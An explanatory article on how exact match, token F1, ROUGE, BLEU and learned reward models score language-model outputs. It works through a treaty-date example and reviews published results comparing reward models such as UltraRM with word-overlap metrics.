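# Scoring generated text with reward models, word overlap and exact match

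## How exact match, word overlap and reward models score a text

A language model is a neural network that writes text, usually in reply to a prompt such as a question or an instruction. Researchers score how good each reply is, both to compare models and to train them. In training, the model is adjusted step by step to raise its score. Software does most of the scoring because human raters are slow and cost money, and a training run can produce far more text than any team could read.

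Exact match, the simplest method, checks whether the text equals a stored answer. An overlap score counts the words the text shares with another text that someone has already accepted as good. The best-known overlap scores are ROUGE, from research on summaries, and BLEU, from research on translation. A reward model is a second neural network, trained on people's choices between responses, that scores a response with a single number.

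The *candidate* is the generated text being scored. A *reference* is a text or short answer taken as correct. Exact match and the overlap scores compare the candidate with a reference, without using the prompt. A reward model takes the prompt and the candidate as input and needs no reference.

Each arrangement omits useful information. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give the example of a question about which types of teachers are retiring the most. The reference is "secondary school teachers" and the candidate is "secondary school". Anyone who has seen the question accepts the shorter answer, but a method that compares only the two strings can't use the question to determine that the missing word doesn't matter. A reward model receives the question but not the reference answer, so it can favour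 a correct date over a wrong one only if its training happened to enable it to tell them apart.

A small example shows how far the methods diverge. The question asks in what year a treaty was signed. There are two references to choose from, the short one "1783" and the sentence "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1783." Five candidates come in:

- A: "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1783."
- B: "Delegates put their names to the agreement in the French capital in 1783."
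- C: "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1793."
- D: "1783"
- E: `**Answer:** 1783` (the asterisks are markup for bold type)

Only C is wrong.

### Exact match and token F1

Exact match gives 1 if the candidate equals the reference and 0 otherwise. Both strings are first cleaned up slightly, so that "1783." matches "1783". The usual clean-up comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its official scoring script, in the copy that Hugging Face hosts, lowercases both strings, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduces runs of spaces to one. If a question has several references, the script keeps the best score. It then averages the scores over all questions, counting unanswered ones as 0.

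This clean-up can cause scoring errors. It deletes all punctuation, including decimal points, so "1.5" and "15" are treated as equal. It also removes the "A" from "Vitamin A". It deletes apostrophes but keeps the letter that follows, so "Napoleon" doesn't match the reference "Napoleon's", another case that Bulian and colleagues collected.

Exact match against the short reference accepts only D. E fails because the clean-up leaves "answer 1783", which differs from the reference. If the sentence were added as a second reference, A would also pass, but B and any other wording not among the references would still fail.

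Token F1 gives partial credit. ("Token" here just means a word after the clean-up.) It combines precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean, and the algebra reduces to something easy to do by hand:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in candidate + words in reference)

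A repeated word counts as shared only as many times as it appears in the text with fewer copies of it. Candidate D scores 1.00 against "1783", E scores 0.67, A 0.25, B 0.17 and C 0. This is a good result because every correct answer scores higher than the wrong one.

The scores themselves are harder to interpret than their order. Bulian and colleagues warn that a scale from 0 to 1 gives a false impression of gradual correctness, as if 0.6 were twice as correct as 0.3. In one of their examples, a question about the weather in Southern California has the reference "infrequent rain" and the candidate "rain". The candidate is wrong but scores 0.67, the same score E gets for a correct date with a label in front. Swapping the candidate and reference also leaves the score unchanged, so adding a useful detail to the reference lowers the score as much as leaving that detail out.

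### ROUGE and BLEU

Both of these count *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words. "In Paris" is a 2-gram, or bigram. ROUGE dates from 2004 and comes in several versions. ROUGE-N in its original form is a recall:

ROUGE-N recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

Adding words to a candidate can raise its recall, and recall doesn't penalize the useless ones. This did little harm when every summary had to fit the same length limit, but for text of any length it is safer to use F1, calculated with the formula above but with n-grams in place of words. Software packages tend to print precision, recall and F1 together, so "ROUGE-1 of 0.4" is ambiguous unless the author specifies which one it is.

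If the reference is instead the sentence, in lower case and without punctuation but with its articles left in, it has eight words. Candidate B has thirteen, and four of them match ("the", "in" twice, and "1783"), so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 8/21, or 0.38. C matches seven words out of eight and gets 0.875. D gets 2/9, or 0.22, and E gets 2/10, or 0.20. C is wrong but scores higher than the three correct answers, because ROUGE-1 gives "was" the same weight as "1783" and C has every word except the one that the question was about.

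Longer n-grams make this worse. Under ROUGE-2, C still scores 0.86, while B drops to 0.11 because "in 1783" is the only bigram it shares with the reference. D and E drop to zero.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The F1 formula then uses the length of that list instead of the number of shared words. The original definition allows recall and precision to have different weights, but equal weights are now common. For the five treaty answers, ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1 because the shared words are already in the same order. The two scores differ for a sentence like "In 1783 in Paris the treaty was signed." It has all eight words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is perfect, but the longest ordered match is "the treaty was signed", which has four words, so its ROUGE-L is 0.50.

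BLEU, from 2002, starts from precision. For n from 1 to 4 it takes p_n, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and combines the four values:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The count is capped, as in ROUGE, so a candidate that repeats "the" gets credit only for as many as the reference contains. Precision has the opposite weakness to recall, because a very short candidate can score high while leaving out most of the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, corrects for this. BP is 1 if c > r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference. BLEU can also use several references. Each n-gram's count is then capped at its highest count in any one reference, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *BLEUBERI*).

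For candidate C the four precisions are 7/8, 6/7, 5/6 and 4/5. Their product is one half, whose fourth root is 0.84, and there is no brevity penalty. D has one word and the reference has eight, so BP is e^(−7), less than a thousandth. B is long enough to avoid the penalty, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so p₃ is zero and the whole product is zero.

BLEU's inventors meant it for a whole test set, where the counts are pooled over many sentences before any division and a zero is rare. Zeros are common on single texts, so researchers who score single texts, including Chang and colleagues, apply smoothing, which puts a small positive value where the zero would be. The table uses BLEU without smoothing.

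| Candidate | Correct? | Exact match with "1783" | Token F1 with "1783" | ROUGE-1 F1 with the sentence | BLEU with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the sentence | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, the paraphrase | yes | 0 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0 |
| C, the wrong year | no | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.84 |
| D, the bare year | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0 |
| E, the labelled year | yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0 |

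Much of the problem here comes from the choice of reference. ROUGE-1 also ranks C last, with a score of zero, when it uses the short reference. But this fix works only for questions that have a short answer, so it can't be used for summaries or letters.

### Reward models

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started with a model they had already trained to summarise Reddit posts. They added a *linear head*, a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the network's internal values, so the model outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. In the usual design, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this layer is applied to the internal values at the last token of the response, when the network has processed the prompt and the whole response.

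At first the weights in the head are random and the number is meaningless. The training data are pairs. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and released about 65,000 such comparisons. (The choices need not come from people: UltraRM, an open reward model of 2023, learned largely from ratings that GPT-4 wrote.)

Something has to connect the scores to the choices, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then the model assumes

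P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two equal scores mean a 50% chance for either response. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the whole network to make the choices that people really made as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

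The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss curve is about seven times as steep when the preferred response trails by 2 as when it leads by 2, so training mostly corrects pairs scored in the wrong order. Lambert reports that developers usually make only one pass over the data, because more passes lead to overfitting.

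The loss contains the two scores only as a difference, and both belong to the same prompt. Add any amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone to every score, and it cancels:

(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + f(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions that differ in this way equivalent, since they imply the same preferences for every pair. The training data therefore gives no basis for choosing between them. A poem that scores higher than an answer about a treaty isn't necessarily the better piece of work, because the poem's prompt may have a larger f(x).

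Stiennon and colleagues shifted their trained reward model's scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. This gives the scale a convenient zero point, but the shift is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't change the offsets between prompts.

If people choose at random in the way that Bradley and Terry's formula assumes, the gap between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that they prefer one response to the other. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether pairwise comparisons alone reveal any true numerical reward beyond the ordering. The doubt is worth taking seriously because, if everyone always prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows, and the gap's final size depends on when training stopped. Large gaps are also hard to measure even when they are real. A gap of 5 implies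 that people choose the better response 99.3% of the time and a gap of 6 implies 99.8%, and it takes a great many comparisons to tell those apart.

A raw score is also not a probability that the response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for anyone who needs a probability. Lambert describes a related model, the outcome reward model, which learns from responses labelled right or wrong instead of from pairs. Its output does estimate the probability that a response is correct, because its training labels record whether each response is right rather than which of two is better.

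The formula makes the chances of the two responses add up to 1, so it doesn't allow "equally good" as a separate outcome. It also gives each response a single score, which always puts the responses in a consistent order. A group of people can prefer a first response to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

Nobody can work out a reward score for the treaty example by hand, because the score comes from billions of multiplications with learned weights. Another reward model would also give different scores. Since all five candidates answer the same prompt, the differences between their scores would at least be the kind that training constrains.

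A close alternative is the *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted to rate a response or pick the better of two. *RewardAnything* (2025) points out that the choice of format affects the amount of computation: comparing every pair among n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so ten responses need 45 comparisons but only ten separate ratings.

### How to test a score

The simplest test of a scoring method is to collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and count how often their choice gets the higher score. That share is the *pairwise agreement*, and random guessing gets 50%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy in the same way, as the share of pairs for which the model ranks the two responses in the same order as their true quality.

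Chang and colleagues ran this test on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. They drew 900 prompts at random, each with two responses and a user's preference, and kept 889. A reward model could score the responses directly. BLEU needed references, which the dataset doesn't have, so they had other language models write some. They also included a simple rule that always picks the longer response. It agreed with the users 65.1% of the time, so a score with 60% agreement on those data is well above chance but worse than picking the longer response.

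Disagreement between people also limits how accurately a reward model can predict their preferences. In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These rates depend on the task and on how different the two responses are, so 77% can't serve as the upper limit for Chatbot Arena. But 100% is an unreasonable target when the judgement is a matter of taste.

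Ties complicate agreement figures, especially for exact match, which has only two values. On the four treaty pairs that set a correct answer against C, ROUGE-1 with the sentence as reference gets one right and three wrong, an agreement of 25%. Exact match with "1783" gets one right (D over C) and ties on the other three. Its agreement is 100% if ties are left out, 62.5% if each counts as half, and 25% if they count as failures. All three rules are defensible, so a published figure for a score that often ties means little unless the rule is given.

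*Kendall's tau* carries the same idea over to a whole ranking. Take every pair of items and count how many the score and the people put in the same order (concordant pairs) and how many in the opposite order (discordant pairs):

tau = (concordant − discordant) / all pairs

Tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, it rescales pairwise agreement as tau = 2 × agreement − 1, so a tau of 0.3 and an agreement of 65% on the same pairs are the same result, though the first looks worse. A common variant for data with ties, tau-b, divides the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs by √(a × b), where a is the number of pairs that the score leaves untied and b is the number that people leave untied. If only correctness counts in the treaty example, ROUGE-1 with the sentence gets (1 − 3)/√(10 × 4), or −0.32. Token F1 with "1783" gets 4/√(10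 × 4), or 0.63. It puts every correct answer above the wrong one but falls short of 1 because it also ranks the correct answers among themselves.

A method can compare single responses to one prompt, or it can compare whole systems using each system's average score over a test set. It can be poor at the first and excellent at the second. Suppose system X is better than system Y, and a score favours X's response on 55% of prompts. On any one prompt, the score is barely more reliable than a coin toss, but over 1,000 independent prompts, it will favour X on the majority with a probability of about 99.9%.

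Averaging over prompts cancels only random errors. If system Y pads its replies and the score favours long texts, the same error recurs on every prompt, and a larger test set just makes the wrong result look more certain. Comparisons also tend to include few systems. Six systems make fifteen pairs, so putting one pair in the wrong order changes Kendall's tau by 0.13.

Training depends on how the score ranks single responses. It has to choose among several that one model has just written to the same prompt, and these are often very similar. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the benchmark's prompts and responses differ a lot from those in training. Benchmarks usually contain fixed sets of prompts and responses, while in training the reward model scores only what the current model writes in response to the training prompts.

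## The case for scoring with a reward model

People who score text with reward models usually hold that a good response is one that people prefer to the alternatives. Resembling a reference then matters only if people like responses that resemble it. For open-ended requests, resemblance is a poor guide to quality because two good answers can share very few words. *RECOM* (2026) measures this overlap using questions from 11,528 Reddit posts. For answers by one language model, Mistral, the average ROUGE-1 F1 was 0.083 on real answer-reference pairs and 0.053 on random ones. That gap is smaller than the scores' standard deviation of 0.039. Taking the best match for each post raises the averages to 0.23 and 0.16, but random pairs still score about 70% as high as real ones.

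A reward model needs no reference, so it can also score responses to prompts that nobody has written a good answer to, such as a request for advice about a first date. It learns from people's choices, so it can in principle learn that some words matter more than others, which a word count can't. Stiennon and colleagues ran the first large test of whether a reward model works better than ROUGE in practice.

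### Reddit summaries

The usual training method in 2020 taught a model to imitate human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues objected that it does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym. ROUGE-1 has the same fault, which is why the text with the wrong year scored so well in the treaty example.

The researchers used Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They kept 123,169 of about 3 million posts, partly by requiring summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to reduce the influence of length. Labellers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries from several sources, including the posters, models trained only to imitate the posters, and models already trained on earlier batches of labellers' choices. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often the labellers' choices matched their own.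 The two main reward models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, or learned weights.

ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary the labellers chose in about 57% of pairs from the imitation-only models. Its agreement with the labellers fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance, on pairs from the better model, trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with the labellers on 62% of those pairs.

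A plausible reason for ROUGE's drop is that it measures closeness to the poster's own summary, and labellers preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to the posters'. The smaller model's summaries beat the reference 61% of the time, and the larger model's did so about 65% of the time after a correction for length. If the candidates are better than the reference, moving closer to it is no improvement, and this problem grows as models improve. Better references might solve it. Chang and colleagues had language models write the references for BLEU, so the objection applies mainly to old references that people wrote in a hurry.

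An agreement of 62% is not impressive in itself, although these pairs were hard to judge because both summaries came from the same model. The reward models also had an advantage over ROUGE, which is not trained, because they were trained on choices made by this project's labellers.

The researchers therefore tested the reward models on summaries of news articles, which the models had not been trained on. The larger model agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time and the smaller one 62.4%. Labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would.

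A scorer can agree with a labeller more often than two labellers agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair 79.1% of labellers favour the same summary. Two random labellers then agree with probability 0.791² + 0.209², or 66.9%, while a scorer that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a single labeller 79.1% of the time, which is the upper limit. If labellers still agree 66.9% of the time but their disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs, the limit is lower, but it can't fall below 66.9%.

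In another test, the researchers took reference summaries and reversed the roles of the people in them. The larger reward model scored the original summary higher 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one 92.9%. Word-overlap metrics are bad at detecting such reversals. "My boss owes my brother money" and "My brother owes my boss money" contain the same six words, so ROUGE-1 gives one a perfect score against the other, and ROUGE-L still gives 0.67. The reward model also receives the original post, which it can use to determine who owes whom.

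The labellers also improved some summaries with the smallest edits they could. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. (It did noticeably worse when the edit made the summary shorter, a sign of length bias.)

The study's main weakness is its choice of metrics for comparison. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) points out that Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward models with ROUGE but not with metrics of semantic similarity, which use neural networks to compare meanings instead of words. Such metrics already existed in 2020. The results therefore show that a reward model beats word overlap on summaries, but not that it beats every method that uses a reference.

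Some later work has filled part of that gap. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) introduces PrefBERT, a scorer trained on long responses with quality ratings, and reports that it gives better training feedback than either ROUGE-L or the semantic metric BERTScore.

Gehrmann regards reward models and learned metrics as the same kind of tool, since both take in a text and return a score for how good it is, but he thinks metrics tend to specialise. To show what a specialised metric can do, he ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark in which the scorer has to pick the translation that people rated higher. On the hard pairs, it got 86% right for English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, and 68% against 61% for English into German. It did clearly worse than GPT-4o when the output was English,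 with 59% against 77% for translations from Chinese. These results fit the argument for learning a score from human judgements, but they weaken the argument for using one large reward model for everything.

Human judgements are expensive, though. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of different sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining another five points from data alone would take roughly 23 times as many comparisons, or 1.5 million. Collecting the existing comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labellers' time.

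### How UltraRM learned its scores

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) got cheaper labels from GPT-4. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, which cover chat, questions with false premises and a wide range of language tasks. For each instruction they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from small open models to GPT-4, which produced 255,864 completions in total. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad responses and a reward model would be less likely to treat style as a sign of quality.

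GPT-4 rated each completion from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its prompt described what each rating meant and contained all four completions at once, to keep the standard consistent. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for every rating. Of any two completions, the one with the higher average across the four aspects counted as better.

Averaging a response's ratings can hide a low one. A response with ratings of 5, 2, 4 and 5 averages 4.0 and beats one with 4, 4, 4 and 3, which averages 3.75. If the 2 is for truthfulness, the reward model is trained to give the less truthful response the higher score.

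The resulting dataset, UltraFeedback, supplied 340,025 pairs for training UltraRM, which started out as Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The training loss differs a little from the standard one. For pairs with numerical ratings, it includes a margin m, the difference between the two ratings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m)

With a margin of 1, two equal scores give a loss of 1.31 instead of 0.69, so training pushes the scores of clearly better and clearly worse responses further apart. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, but because of the margin, UltraRM scores can't be read this way.

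Human choices account for 55% of the 749,702 pairs in UltraRM's training data, despite the common objection that most of its labels came from another model. Stanford SHP, which uses Reddit users' votes, supplied 198,556 of these pairs, and Anthropic's data on helpful responses supplied 118,263. The other 92,858 came from OpenAI's summary data, a larger set than the 64,832 comparisons counted in the 2020 paper. UltraFeedback, whose labels did come from a model, makes up the remaining 45% of the training data.

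GPT-4 is still the largest single source, so it matters how much UltraRM depends on it. Cui and colleagues trained two other versions that help to answer this. One learned from UltraFeedback alone. The other kept the human data but replaced the average of the four ratings with a single overall score, which GPT-4 had given while writing a critique of each response. They tested all three on pairs that people had labelled. The figures are pairwise agreement in per cent:

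| Test set | UltraRM | UltraFeedback only | Single overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| OpenAI summaries | 74.0 | 66.8 | 73.0 |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7 | 68.4 | 73.6 |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2 | 65.1 | 62.0 |
| Average | 71.0 | 66.8 | 69.9 |

The version trained only on GPT-4's ratings matched people's preferences about two thirds of the time on every set. It also beat Ziya, which averaged 60.1%, the best of the open rivals with results on all four sets. So GPT-4's ratings carry a good deal of information about what people prefer.

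The human data raised agreement by 4 to 7 points on the first three sets, but the human training data came from those same sets. It added only 0.1 points on WebGPT, a collection of answers to questions that was not in UltraRM's training data, so very little of the benefit carried over. The 71.0% average therefore overstates how well UltraRM would do on unfamiliar material, and the 65.2% on WebGPT is a better guess.

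Cui and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with people's. Three students judged 400 pairs, with ties allowed, so random guessing would get 33%. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, while any two students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time, so GPT-4 predicted a student's judgments at least as well as another student did. It agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time.

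It was less dependable on coding, maths and logic, where it gave the authors' model fewer ties and more losses than the students did. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were close to the students' verdicts. Labels on such prompts therefore deserve less trust than labels on essays.

### Comparing systems by reward

To compare two systems with UltraRM, an evaluator gives both the same prompts and scores every response. Evaluators commonly summarise the scores as either each system's mean reward or a win rate, the share of prompts on which one system's response scores higher than the other's. Because the prompts are the same, the part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels in both comparisons.

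The two summaries can rank systems differently. Suppose system X beats system Y by 0.5 on nine prompts and loses by 6 on the tenth. X wins on 90% of prompts, but Y's mean reward is higher by 0.15. Converting each gap to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate that people would prefer X's response 56% of the time on average, though UltraRM's margins make that conversion rough. The tenth response is worth reading before choosing among these measures, because X may have produced something terrible or UltraRM may have made a mistake, and the mean would be the same either way.

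The reward scale also has no natural zero. A mean reward of 0.64 can't be interpreted on its own, whereas an exact match average of 0.64 means that 64% of the answers matched a reference. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, plotted the scores of several reward models and found few centred on zero. The lack of a zero is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a response is good enough to use, since the best of five bad responses still gets the highest score of the five.

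Reward model scores have no fixed scale, but this does little harm when comparing systems. An evaluator can take a fixed set of baseline responses and report how often a system outscores them, from 0 to 100%, with 50% as parity. This again requires texts to compare against. Unlike references, they don't have to be correct, but the result depends on how good they are.

An average over different kinds of prompts can hide large differences, even when people do the judging. Cui and colleagues used UltraRM to train a chat model, UltraLM, and then had GPT-4 and human judges compare its responses with those of older OpenAI models on 266 prompts from three benchmarks. The average win rates were close, at 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the people, but they combined two disagreements of more than ten points that almost cancelled out. On Evol-Instruct, UltraLM's win rate was 68.1% according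 to people and 57.1% according to GPT-4. On UltraChat, it was 46.3% according to people and 61.0% according to GPT-4.

The same project allows a rough comparison between UltraRM and exact match. The researchers tested UltraLM before and after training it to raise its UltraRM score. Its average win rate on chat prompts, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. Its average exact match score on a group of question-answering and multiple-choice tests rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 19.4% to 22.1%, while its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 85.0% to 83.5%.

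The training may have made responses more likeable without teaching the model many facts, which is how Cui and colleagues interpret the results. The figures can't show whether UltraRM and exact match would rate the same responses differently, because the chat prompts and the tests are different. Even a perfect reward model might not have raised exact match by much, since the tests score only a bare answer such as "yes" or "B", not how well it is explained. But the figures do show that a large gain in preference can come with almost no gain in exact match, so an evaluator who cares about factual accuracy shouldn't rely on reward alone.

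### UltraRM against later reward models

UltraRM came out in 2023 and was a sensible default for a while. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) included it among its reward models because it had strong results on open preference benchmarks. Other models quickly overtook it on RewardBench, the benchmark introduced by Lambert and colleagues.

Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The researchers favoured pairs with a checkable difference, such as a bug or a wrong fact, and people verified the pairs. This makes the choice of the better response less a matter of taste. The exception is the Prior Sets column in the table, which contains older preference data, including test sets from the same collections that UltraRM had trained on. It counts for half as much as the other columns in the overall score.

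| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13 billion) | 68.2 | 96.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 62.4 | 72.9 |
| Eurus-RM (7 billion) | 81.6 | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

ArmoRM led these standings in 2024. FsfairX (83.6) and Starling-RM-34B (81.4) also scored well above UltraRM, as did general models used as judges, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro (88.1). UltraRM's row comes from the paper's full leaderboard. The paper's more detailed tables list UltraRM at 58.6 for Chat Hard and 54.3 for Safety, but its overall score of 68.2 matches the leaderboard figures.

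UltraRM does almost as well as ArmoRM on ordinary chat, where one response is usually much better than the other. It does much worse when both responses look good. Many Chat Hard items pair a correct response with a polished answer to a slightly different prompt. UltraRM's accuracy was between 43.5% and 53.2% on the four groups of items designed as traps, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 85.0% and 86.5% on the section's two ordinary groups. It seems better at recognizing what a good response generally looks like than at checking whether the response answers the question.

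The Safety score has a different explanation. Cui and colleagues write that they had not set out to include safety-oriented conversations, so UltraRM had little opportunity to learn when a refusal is better. It scored refusal above compliance only 18% of the time for dangerous requests and 21% of the time for offensive ones. On harmless questions that contain alarming words, where the right choice is to answer, it preferred the answer 94.8% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at mean reward could therefore rank a chatbot higher because it helps with dangerous requests.

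Gehrmann argues that what counts as a correct refusal depends on the product and the organisation behind it, so a reward model that has learned one organisation's rules doesn't transfer easily to another. He therefore doubts that general benchmarks for reward models are much use. That seems too strong for the Reasoning section, since a program with a bug is worse under any organisation's policy, but it is a fair criticism of assuming that everyone prefers the same thing.

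UltraRM scores only 62.4% on Reasoning because it has no reference. Each item pairs a correct solution to a maths problem with a faulty one, or working code with code that contains a bug, and the two often differ by only a word or two. Without the right answer, a scorer has to work out which solution is correct. ArmoRM's 97.3% shows that a small reward model can do this without a reference.

Researchers can also give the reward model a reference. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a project on writing peer reviews and the replies to them, does this with the reward model POLAR-7B, which scores each text against a human-level review or reply. The paper reports BLEU and ROUGE only as secondary diagnostics, because texts by different writers rarely share four words in a row. This argument for a learned score doesn't depend on the claim that references are unnecessary.

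Later reward models also make many mistakes on difficult comparisons. *RM-Bench* (2024) sorts its pairs into three levels of difficulty. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest models it tests, gets 89.0% of the easy pairs right but 46.6% of the hard ones. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, with about forty times as many parameters, gets 56.1% of the hard pairs right.

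## The case for word-overlap scores

Anyone can check an overlap score by listing the words that the candidate and the reference share, which isn't possible with a reward model's score. An overlap score also doesn't go out of date, whereas UltraRM soon did. It compares the candidate with an answer that someone has accepted as good, so a polished answer to a slightly different question will usually share fewer words with the reference. UltraRM often didn't penalize such answers.

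BLEU's formula is fixed, but the programs that compute it differ in how they split text into words and how they smooth zero counts, and both choices change the score. Two BLEU scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same program with the same settings and references. Gehrmann notes that researchers have often criticised evaluation metrics for unclear design and irreproducible results.

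Word-overlap scores are also fast to compute. Chang and colleagues timed two BLEU programs and two reward models on a single response. The faster BLEU program took 0.8 milliseconds, a reward model with 8 billion parameters took 39, and one with 27 billion took 73. At those speeds, a million responses would take 13 minutes, 11 hours and 20 hours, respectively. The slower BLEU program, which they used in their experiments, took 4.8 milliseconds, so it was about eight times as fast as the smaller reward model.

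The references cost money too, but not much if a language model writes them. Chang and colleagues paid $352 to have four models write references for 50,000 prompts, and two thirds of that was spent on Anthropic's Claude. But every new prompt needs a new reference, whereas a reward model has to be trained only once.

None of this matters if the scores are wrong, and overlap scores have a poor reputation. Their defenders blame much of this on the references. For example, when ROUGE fell to chance on the 2020 summaries, it was comparing each candidate with a single summary written by a Reddit user for their own post.

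### A test with better references

Chang and colleagues tested this defence on their 889 Chatbot Arena prompts. They first removed conversations in which the user had declared a tie, or in which the prompt or either response had fewer than 10 words or more than 512 tokens. Five strong models from 2025 wrote the references: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-Max. They compared word-overlap scores with two Skywork reward models, which ranked 4th and 11th on RewardBench.

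| Scoring method | Agreement with users (%) |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9 |
| Always pick the longer response | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5 |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72 |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2 |
| Skywork reward model (8 billion) | 76.7 |
| Skywork reward model (27 billion) | 77.6 |

Chang and colleagues give two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in their paper's introduction and 77.6% in its results section. Both are still in the latest version, from October 2025. The second is more likely to be right, because it appears next to the smaller model's result and the first would mean the larger model scored lower than the smaller one.

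The choice affects how well BLEU compares. At 75.6%, the reward model would be ahead on about 12 of the 889 pairs, and at 77.6% it is ahead on about 30. With a sample this size, each figure is uncertain by about three points either way, so neither gap is large. Still, the abstract's claim that BLEU "matches" strong reward models is slightly overstated. BLEU with five references comes close to them and is clearly better than picking the longer response.

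That is a remarkable result for a formula from 2002 that doesn't use the prompt. It also shows that overlap differences as small as those in *RECOM* needn't be a problem for this purpose, since even a small difference is enough to choose between two responses.

### Why shared words can track preferences

More references cover more ways of saying the same thing. In the treaty example, candidate B ("Delegates put their names to the agreement in the French capital in 1783") got a BLEU score of zero against the only reference. Suppose a second reference reads "Delegates signed the agreement in the French capital in 1783." Now 9 of B's 13 words match, along with 7 of its 12 bigrams, 6 of its 11 three-word runs and 5 of its 10 four-word runs:

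BLEU = (9/13 × 7/12 × 6/11 × 5/10)^(1/4) = 0.58

The second reference has ten words and B has thirteen, so there is no brevity penalty. Adding one reference has raised a correct paraphrase's score from 0 to 0.58.

More references can keep BLEU from scoring good answers too low, but candidate C still scores 0.84 with the wrong year, 1793. A bad answer that copies most of a good one can get a high score however many references are added.

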